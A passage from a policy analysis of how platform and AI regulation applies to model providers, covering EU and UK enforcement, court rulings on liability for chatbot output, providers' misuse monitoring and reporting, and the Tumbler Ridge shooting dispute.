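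No other case has led to a fine. In 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over addictive design, and against four pornography sites over access by children. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can still answer. The Commission also opened an investigation into Snapchat's protection of minors. In November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

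The newest case, from 3 December 2026, concerns fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports investigators' estimate that millions of these advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images of public figures who supposedly got rich from an investment. Meta identified the risk in its first assessment, and the risk remained largely unchanged through the next three. If the Commission confirms its preliminary finding, Meta will have reported the same problem four years in a row without doing enough about it.

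The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act also requires companies to assess and reduce risks, but it covers small services as well as large ones. Its first main duties took effect in March 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom's fines in 2025 were much smaller than the EU's and went to much smaller companies. They included £20,000 for 4chan, which had ignored requests for information; £50,000 for the operator of a nudify site without proper age checks; and £1 million for the pornography company AVS Group. The UK can therefore act against sites too small for the DSA's strictest duties, but such sites are often harder to pressure. 4chan, for example, sued Ofcom in a US court before Ofcom fined it.

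### Did platforms change what they do?

The clearest changes followed cases about a specific feature. In 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over the addictive potential of a TikTok program that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok then withdrew the program from the EU. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by promising to make illegal posts easier to report. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that users had needed up to 20 clicks to report a post.

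Both are real product changes that outsiders can verify by opening the app. It is harder to show that the yearly cycle of assessment and audit changes anything by itself. The scam advertisements suggest that a company can complete the cycle four times while the risk stays about the same. Companies may also have made improvements that never led to a case, but the public records are too inconsistent for outsiders to identify them.

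It is too early to judge what the fines on X, Temu and AliExpress have achieved. X's six-month period runs until January 2027. Temu has promised to analyze the risks of its own site, use "reliable metrics" and examine whether its recommendations promote illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months from late October to produce an interim assessment. The Board and the Commission have until about 20 December to respond to AliExpress's plan.

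The process is slow even when it works. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024, roughly 28 months before that interim assessment is due. AI companies replace their models several times in that time, so a finding about one model could arrive long after its users had moved to another.

### Did the duties reduce harm?

These studies counted records, compared reports or used people's accounts of their work, but none measured harm. The evidence on NetzDG is stronger, partly because researchers could compare Germany with Austria. The DSA's duties apply across the whole EU, so the most convenient comparison, between member states with and without the duties, isn't available.

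Researchers could compare the EU with other countries, but companies sometimes make the same change everywhere. They could also compare platforms just above and just below 45 million users, although there are few such platforms, and the reported user numbers are too unreliable to show whether some of them are above or below that number.

Repeating the test purchases from Temu would be more practical. After Temu has carried out its plan, the Commission could have the same organization buy the same kinds of chargers and toys and see whether fewer fail. It would have to compare the share of unsafe products rather than the total number, because a €3 customs charge on cheap parcels from China took effect in July 2026 and may reduce sales whatever Temu does. Testing a few smaller shops would also help show whether sellers of the worst products have moved there.

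## Is a model provider a host, a search engine or an author?

Platform safe harbors cover material that someone else supplied. When a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local accountant went to prison for fraud, it is less obvious whose statement that is. A safe harbor may protect the company behind the chatbot if the law treats the statement as someone else's. Otherwise, the company is in much the same position as a newspaper that printed it.

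| If the provider counts as | In the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A host | Section 230 blocks most claims, and the DMCA's takedown procedure covers copyright | It is not liable if it acts promptly once it has actual knowledge |
| A search engine | Much the same, with a DMCA shield for links | The DSA does not settle which shield applies; German courts have required action only after notice of an obvious violation |
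| An author | No shield | No shield |

In the EU, this classification also affects how much monitoring a government can demand. Article 8 of the DSA, which forbids general monitoring obligations, protects only intermediaries. If a company is the author of its model's outputs, Article 8 would not stop legislators from requiring it to check every output.

### The case for each side

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain why a model's output looks like new material. A language model generally predicts the next words from the user's prompt and what it has already written, rather than copying from a particular work, so it can produce claims that nobody has made before. For example, an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, a subject on which he had written academic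 articles.

No user or website had accused Lemley of anything, so the company is the obvious source of the accusation. It loses Section 230's protection even if it is only partly responsible for creating the content.

Providers can reply that the model produces nothing until a user asks, and that it learned to write from other people's text. Courts have protected algorithms that sort or match users' posts on the ground that the algorithms are "content neutral". Nolan (2025) explains in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* that a provider might make the same argument for a model that applies the same neutral processing to whatever users type.

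The comparison with sorting is weak, because sorting leaves a post's words unchanged, while a model writes new sentences. The point about users is stronger, since some users supply the harmful content themselves. Henderson and his co-authors reject both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want courts to look at how each system works. Their approach seems right, because one chatbot can quote a newspaper and make up a crime in the same conversation.

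### From quoting to following instructions

Suppose a newspaper reported that an accountant named Berg testified as a witness at a fraud trial. A chatbot that displays that sentence with a link is acting as a search engine, showing words the newspaper wrote. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that immunity often still applies to this "extractive" use of AI.

If the chatbot summarizes the article, the answer depends on what the model changed. If the newspaper wrongly reported that Berg was convicted and the chatbot accurately shortened the report, the false claim came from the newspaper. But if the newspaper called her a witness and the summary called her a defendant, the model added the harmful claim. A court can check this by comparing the summary with its source if the chatbot searched the web and kept a record of the pages it used. When an answer draws only on the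 model's training, there may be no source to compare it with.

Suppose that no source connects Berg with any crime, and the chatbot invents a conviction when a user asks about her. The argument that the output is the provider's own content is strongest in this case, because the user supplied only a name and a question, and no third party made the accusation.

The case for treating the provider as an author is weakest when a user types, "Write a news story saying that Berg stole $40,000 from her clients." If the chatbot only corrected the grammar of a story the user had already written, few people would call the provider its author. But a model asked to write the story will probably add details, such as a quote from a prosecutor, that make the lie more believable. Under a strict reading of Section 230, the provider would then be partly responsible for developing the story.

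These distinctions could influence how companies build chatbots. If a provider is protected from liability when it quotes sources but not when it summarizes them, it has a reason to show users snippets even when a plain explanation would help them more.

Authorship matters less for many kinds of misuse. Instructions for writing malware can be accurate, and the harm comes from what the user does with them. Even if the provider has no immunity, a victim must persuade a court that the provider is responsible for the user's crime. The claim in *Taamneh* failed on this point. Tran (2026) notes in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that a White House framework would stop states from imposing that responsibility on developers.

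### Rulings in the United States

Few American courts have had to decide whether Section 230 covers AI output, partly because AI companies have avoided asking them to.

| Case | Stage of the main ruling | Role of Section 230 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI did not rely on it | OpenAI won under defamation law |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Motion to dismiss, May 2025 | The company did not rely on it | Most claims went forward; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
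| *Bouck v. Meta* | Motion to dismiss, March 2026 | The judge rejected the defense | Dismissed in June 2026 under securities law |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* | Motion to dismiss, March 2026 | The judge accepted the defense | Dismissed |

In *Walters*, ChatGPT had falsely linked a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI argued that nobody could reasonably have understood the output as a statement of fact. Tran suggests that the company avoided invoking Section 230 because it had little to gain from testing the law in a case it could win anyway. That is a guess about its motives, but OpenAI's win shows that a provider can defeat a claim about its model's own words without a safe harbor.

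*Garcia* concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The plaintiffs described the chatbot as a defectively designed product, much as the parents in *Lemmon v. Snap* had described a filter. Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who worked on the case against Character.AI, told Nolan that by not claiming Section 230, the company had in a way admitted that the defense probably would not work.

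The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge responded that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she did not rule that the chatbot was defective or that AI output can never be speech.

Meta did raise Section 230 in *Bouck*, which Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* describes. Investors had lost money in a "pump-and-dump" scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares, after seeing advertisements for it on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to accompany an advertiser's message.

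Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the fraudsters' "inspiration". He still considered the language "the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the claims under Section 230. This resembles the example of the user who asks for a false news story, because the fraudsters decided what lie to tell and Meta allegedly helped write it.

On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth*, in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements. He found that the fraudsters alone had created the content. The two rulings are unusually easy to compare because the judge, the company and the type of fraud were the same. The outcomes depended on whether Meta's software had allegedly written the advertisements or only distributed them.

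The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to make false statements that led people to buy shares. They then lost because that argument made their case one of securities fraud, and a federal statute bars large state-law suits of that kind. In July another ruling dismissed two similar cases for the same reason. The March decision is one trial judge's view, based on unproven allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it.

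Meta also said in that case that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. The judge replied that the company could not claim ignorance after choosing to have a program do the first check. Goldman thinks the judge treated the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something too superficially. If every warning from a model provider's scanning software counted as the company's own knowledge, the Prodigy problem would return.

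### Rulings in Germany

German courts have gone further in treating AI output as the provider's own statement. In August 2025, the chatbot Grok's X account replied to a user with a list of organizations that supposedly depended on government money. One of them, a German association, denied receiving any. Hamburg's regional court, LG Hamburg (2025), issued an interim injunction against the company behind the account.

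The court reasoned that the company had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. It added that users would take the claims seriously because Grok described its own answers as based on facts. The decision is short, and the company had submitted nothing to show that the claim was true.

Munich's regional court gave a fuller analysis on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search links. When someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, changing company names and ignored complaints. Its leading source, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher.

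Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that readers could check the links. It relied on rulings in which Germany's highest civil court had held that search engines need to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The court had reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it finds.

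The Munich judges found that neither point applied to the overviews. People can search without them, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The overview had its own wording and structure, and it included claims that none of the linked pages contained, so the publisher would have nobody to sue over those claims if Google were not responsible. The court therefore denied Google the DSA's protection for hosts.

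The judges considered a milder rule under which Google would have to check an overview only after a complaint. They did not need to decide whether that rule applied, because the publisher had complained on 2 February and a similar overview appeared on 10 February. But they would not have limited the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than authorship, since they would have to investigate complaints that are not clearly right or wrong.

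An injunction did not require the finding of authorship, since the DSA lets courts order even a protected host to stop an infringement. The finding would matter more in a claim for damages. The judges also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinion was produced by an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. A provider could therefore face an author's liability without an author's full protection for free speech. The ruling is not final, and Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026).

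Four days later, Grünecker reports, a Berlin court took a different view, reasoning that users understand AI search summaries as summaries of other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework. The two decisions do not directly conflict, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition. The court had to decide whether the summary was the company's own commercial communication, not whether the company had defamed anyone. But the two courts disagree about how ordinary people understand an AI summary, and a survey could help settle that.

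The question is different for text that a model has memorized, because someone else wrote the words. In November 2025, the Munich court ruled on a suit by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. Its decision, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats a text memorized in a language model as a copy under German copyright law. To infer that a model had memorized a work, the judges compared the original with the model's responses to simple prompts.

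A provider's usual defenses fit poorly when its model reproduces song lyrics. Other people wrote the words, but the provider chose to train the model on them, whereas a host stores what its users upload. The provider also can't easily blame the user when a simple request is enough to produce the lyrics.

### The EU classifies ChatGPT as a search engine

The European Commission had to classify a whole service, while the courts were considering individual statements. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months, above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. OpenAI said the figure covered search and "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). In April 2026 a Commission spokesman still said that language models needed case-by-case analysis (The Star, *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital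 Services Act*, 2026).

OpenAI's count had grown to about 159.1 million monthly search users in the six months to the end of March 2026, Search Engine Journal reports. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must meet the DSA's systemic-risk duties by January 2027 (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. Its search audience has since reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

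In its brief published reasoning, the Commission says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web" (European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The law defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Six months before the designation, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued that "in any format" includes a written answer as well as a list of links.

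A chatbot's classification depends partly on where the company puts it, so two similar models could fall into different categories. A Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website, but that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

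According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA's strictest rules, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, fears that emotional dependency and manipulative design could also fall outside those rules.

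There is a reasonable argument for wider coverage. OpenAI must assess risks from its search engine and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission also says it can investigate "any related system" where applicable. But it had not published the full decision by early September, so outsiders could not tell how much it meant to cover.

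The Next Web argues that the Commission's alternative, calling ChatGPT an online platform, would have implied that its output was third-party material and would have shielded OpenAI from liability. That probably exaggerates the label's effect, because designation adds duties, while protection from liability depends on who supplied the information. Google Search is also a designated search engine, and the Munich court still treated its AI Overviews as Google's own statements.

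Another, simpler reason not to call ChatGPT a platform is that it normally answers only the person who asked. The Commission gave Reddit and Roblox that label because their users share material with the public.

OpenAI could still use the designation to argue that Article 8 protects at least its search function from a general monitoring obligation, because the law defines a search engine as an intermediary service. ChatGPT also acts as a host when it stores a file a user uploads. OpenAI's help page has a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which applies to hosts. One product can therefore be a host for the file, a search engine for the links and an author for the paragraph it writes about them.

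### When another company builds the app

Many people use a model through another company's app, and that company pays the provider for API access. Suppose an app helps homeowners choose tradespeople, and its maker has instructed the model to warn users about dishonest firms. A user asks about a plumber, and the model's answer includes a made-up fraud conviction. The model provider trained and ran the model, the app maker wrote the instructions and displayed the answer, and the user only asked a question.

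Under Section 230, the app maker could argue that the false claim came from "another information content provider", meaning the company that runs the model. That company could answer that the app maker's instruction to look for dishonesty helped produce the claim. Both could be right, and a court would have to examine what each contributed.

*Bouck* also involved three parties: the fraudster who typed the message, Meta, whose tool allegedly expanded it, and the investor who read the result. But Meta ran both the tool and the site that carried the advertisement. If the tool had belonged to a separate AI company, Meta's position would have been closer to its position in *Suddeth*, where it kept its immunity, and the AI company would have been the more natural defendant.

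The German rulings suggest different answers about whom the plumber should sue. The Hamburg court held the operator of the account responsible because the statement appeared there, which suggests that the plumber should sue the app maker. The Munich court relied on Google both offering the AI to users and controlling its algorithms. With API access, the app maker offers the AI to users, while the model provider controls the algorithms. The app maker can remove the false answer or change its instructions to the model, but only the provider can retrain the model.

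The DSA's risk duties may not apply to the model provider in this arrangement. The Commission said in 2025 that AI models could come under the law if they were "integrated into another service already designated" (Agence Europe). A very large social network that added a chatbot would have to assess the chatbot's risks, even if it had bought the model from someone else. But the threshold of 45 million users applies to each service separately. If a thousand apps with 50,000 different users each relied on the same model, the model would reach 50 million people, and no app would come close to the threshold.

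## What do model providers already monitor and report?

Model providers scan conversations, close accounts and publish descriptions of misuse, mostly without being legally required to. Existing legal duties generally cover what a provider must report once it has found something, rather than how hard it must look.

### What a provider can see and do

An API provider can log requests and answers, and can also see which account sent each request, when, with what files, and how the customer pays. Combining this information often reveals more than any single message. One request for an email asking a bank's customers to confirm their details is weak evidence of fraud, because the bank itself might want such an email. If forty accounts paid for with the same card all request that email in different languages, fraud is the more likely explanation.

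A website host usually sees what a user has decided to publish, while a model provider may see the same person weeks earlier, when they are still planning, researching or fantasizing. The provider therefore has a better chance of preventing harm, but its evidence is harder to interpret because, for example, most people who ask how a poison works never poison anyone.

The mildest response is for the model to refuse a request. Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "possible malware", to block requests or send them to staff. They can suspend or close an account, warn other companies, or contact the police. Google says it counters abuse of Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

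Some evidence comes from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who start with leads from the company's detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. They work out what a user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. The company then bans the accounts involved. A tip from a partner can be essential because the provider can see a fraudulent email its model wrote but not the victim who received it.

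### What limits the provider's view

Some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the provider does not keep requests or answers after processing them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, but an investigator who receives a tip a month later cannot read the conversation.

Many businesses also buy access to a model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of from its developer. The cloud company then manages the customer's account and, depending on the contract, may be the only company that holds the customer's requests to the model. A monitoring duty that applied only to developers could miss this traffic. Apps built on a model create a similar gap, because an app's thousands of users may look like one customer to the model provider.

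Even a company with complete records sees only its own part of a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious users typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos or their audience.

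Account details can also point to the wrong person. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The payment details on such an account belong to the company whose key was stolen.

### What the misuse reports contain

The largest providers publish case studies of the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing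 data and demanding payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

These descriptions are far more detailed than a copyright notice. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to plan and run much of the work, so the company could reconstruct their targets, tools and methods in more detail than any victim's complaint would have given. It shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

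An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Of these accounts, 560 (about 67.3%) had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware.

OpenAI's February update, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies: three on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on what the company calls "virtual targeting".

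Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and Mandiant, a Google business that helps organizations after a cyberattack, so Google can compare what attackers ask a model with what victims find on their computers. In May it described Google's first case of an attacker with a "zero-day exploit" that Google believes AI helped develop. Such exploits use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The attacker planned to use this one widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented that.

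### What these reports cannot show

None of these numbers measures how common misuse is. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. The figure of 832 counts only the accounts Anthropic banned, not the attackers it missed. If that count doubled next year, the cause could be more attacks or more investigators at Anthropic.

Percentages among banned accounts can mislead too. Suppose half of all attackers use a model to write malware and half use it only to write deceptive emails. If the company catches 40% of the malware writers and 20% of the email writers, two-thirds of the banned accounts will belong to malware writers. A reader might conclude that malware is the more common misuse, when the company is just better at detecting it.

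A similar problem affects comparisons between models. Only one of Anthropic's September cases involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and that was a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The company credits safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well work, but attackers might also have had less access to those models or been harder to detect on them. Distinguishing these explanations would require usage figures and tests of how much misuse the monitoring misses.

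The companies also choose what to publish and when. A provider that finds and describes fifty operations may look more dangerous than one that barely searches and has nothing to describe. The reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen and that monitoring can catch some of them, but they don't reliably show which company is safest.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real provider:

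- Users have one billion conversations, and one in 100,000 is dangerous, which makes 10,000 dangerous conversations.
- The filter detects 99% of those, or 9,900, and misses 100.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,990,000 harmless conversations, or about one million.

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the provider closed every flagged account or reported every flag to the police, almost everyone affected would have done nothing dangerous. As with YouTube's moderation figures, the filter's overall accuracy of about 99.9% would not show how many flags are wrong.

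Human review helps, but it takes time and reviewers make mistakes. At five minutes per flag, the review would take about 84,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 42 full-time employees. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of the flagged dangerous conversations and wrongly judge 1% of the flagged harmless ones to be dangerous. They would then refer 8,910 dangerous conversations to the police along with about 10,000 harmless ones. More than half the referrals would still be wrong, and 1,090 dangerous conversations would never reach the police.

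If the provider set a stricter threshold that cut the filter's false alarm rate to 0.01% and its detection rate to 80%, staff would have about 108,000 flags to read instead of a million, but the filter would miss 2,000 dangerous conversations instead of 100. With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Better evidence can reduce both, for example when staff review an account's whole history instead of one alarming message.

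How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what happens after it. A wrong refusal wastes a minute of a user's time, while a wrong referral to police can bring armed officers to someone's door. A law that set one accuracy target for both would be too strict about refusals or too lax about referrals.

### Child abuse material: a duty to report but not to search

The United States has long required online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a provider that gains actual knowledge of such material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children.

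A company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. Section 2258B protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make. The reporting duty covers services that carry messages or offer storage or processing to the public, which plausibly includes a model offered through an API.

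Under subsection (f) of the statute, a provider need not monitor its users, read their communications or look for evidence of these crimes. It must report what it finds, so a company that scans nothing may have little to report. Many large companies scan anyway, often by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

One reason for leaving out a duty to search is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches by the government but not searches that a private company conducts for its own purposes. If a law forced a company to search, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government. A defendant could then ask the court to exclude the evidence because there was no warrant. A mandatory search could catch more offenders but make some of them harder to convict.

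Courts have applied this reasoning to the later steps. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email. NCMEC then opened the email and three other attachments that AOL had not viewed. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC had acted as a government body or agent and carried out a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no employee had looked at. Other appeals courts have been more willing to rely on such matches.

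A match with a known image is strong evidence, but a classifier's guess that a new conversation describes a planned crime is much weaker, so police could find it harder to justify a search based only on that guess. If an employee reads the conversation before referring it, the police learn no more than the company already knew. Staff review may therefore matter legally as well as for accuracy.

According to its published figures, OpenAI made 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it made in the first half of 2024. Abuse may have risen far less, because ChatGPT also gained users, more of its features accepted images, and the company expanded its capacity to review them.

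NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found the material in data it collected to train AI. Amazon's reports concerned images already circulating elsewhere, not customers' use of its models. NCMEC complained that nobody could act on these reports because they included too little information about where the images came from. A count of reports can therefore combine users' crimes with contaminated training data, and it does not measure how useful the reports were.

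### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

OpenAI had no comparable federal duty when a user's conversations suggested violence. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before taking her own life.

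OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police when activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. The company decided that the account did not meet that threshold, and defended its caution by saying that an unexpected police visit can be distressing. The illustrative calculation above supports some caution, because a low threshold would send police to many harmless people.

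In this case, however, the filter had flagged the account and staff had agreed that it broke the rules, so a more sensitive filter would not have changed what happened in June. Accounts differ about the decision that followed. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them.

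Banning a user also differs from removing a post. Once a host deletes a post, nobody can see it on that site, but a banned user who may be planning violence is still free to carry it out, and the provider can no longer see what they are doing. Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company discovered it only after her name became public.

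### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases. OpenAI has also made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June.

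O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds and more referrals of distressed users to local helplines. These are OpenAI's own commitments, and it could revise them. The letter did not include figures on how often the company reports users to the police or how often those reports prove justified, though O'Leary promised to work on transparency about these figures.

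O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. But looser criteria do not help with an old case unless somebody reopens it. A referral rule could require providers to review their most serious past bans whenever they change the threshold.

Altman apologized in April for not alerting the police (DW). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He had earlier called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report. A public threshold would take part of the decision away from the company and apply the same test to its competitors. Whoever sets it would still have to define how much evidence makes violence likely enough to report, a question on which OpenAI's reviewers disagreed.

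### The lawsuits

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants damages and an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), citing the Guardian. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Survivors and relatives have also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims.

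On 7 December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits, days after a judge refused to keep all of the conversations sealed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarizes the motion from a TechCrunch report. OpenAI argues that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. California's highest court established that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), partly because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

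A therapist knows the patient, has training in assessing danger and sees a few dozen people, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. But in this case OpenAI had gone beyond automatic processing, and its staff had read parts of the conversations and considered whether to call the police. A court could limit the duty to cases that staff have reviewed in this way, so that a company would not have to examine every chat. A company could then avoid the duty by reviewing less, however, which is the same problem as in Prodigy.

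OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures support its argument that the model did not simply go along with her, but the plaintiffs can also use them to ask why so many refusals did not lead to another review. Some of the exchanges took place after updates in fall 2025, when the first account was already closed. ChatGPT seems to have refused messages one at a time without alerting anyone to the pattern.

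### Which incidents must providers report?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

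| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 (companies that signed it) | A serious incident that the model caused or may have caused | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
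| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | Set under national law or the Act |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
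| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

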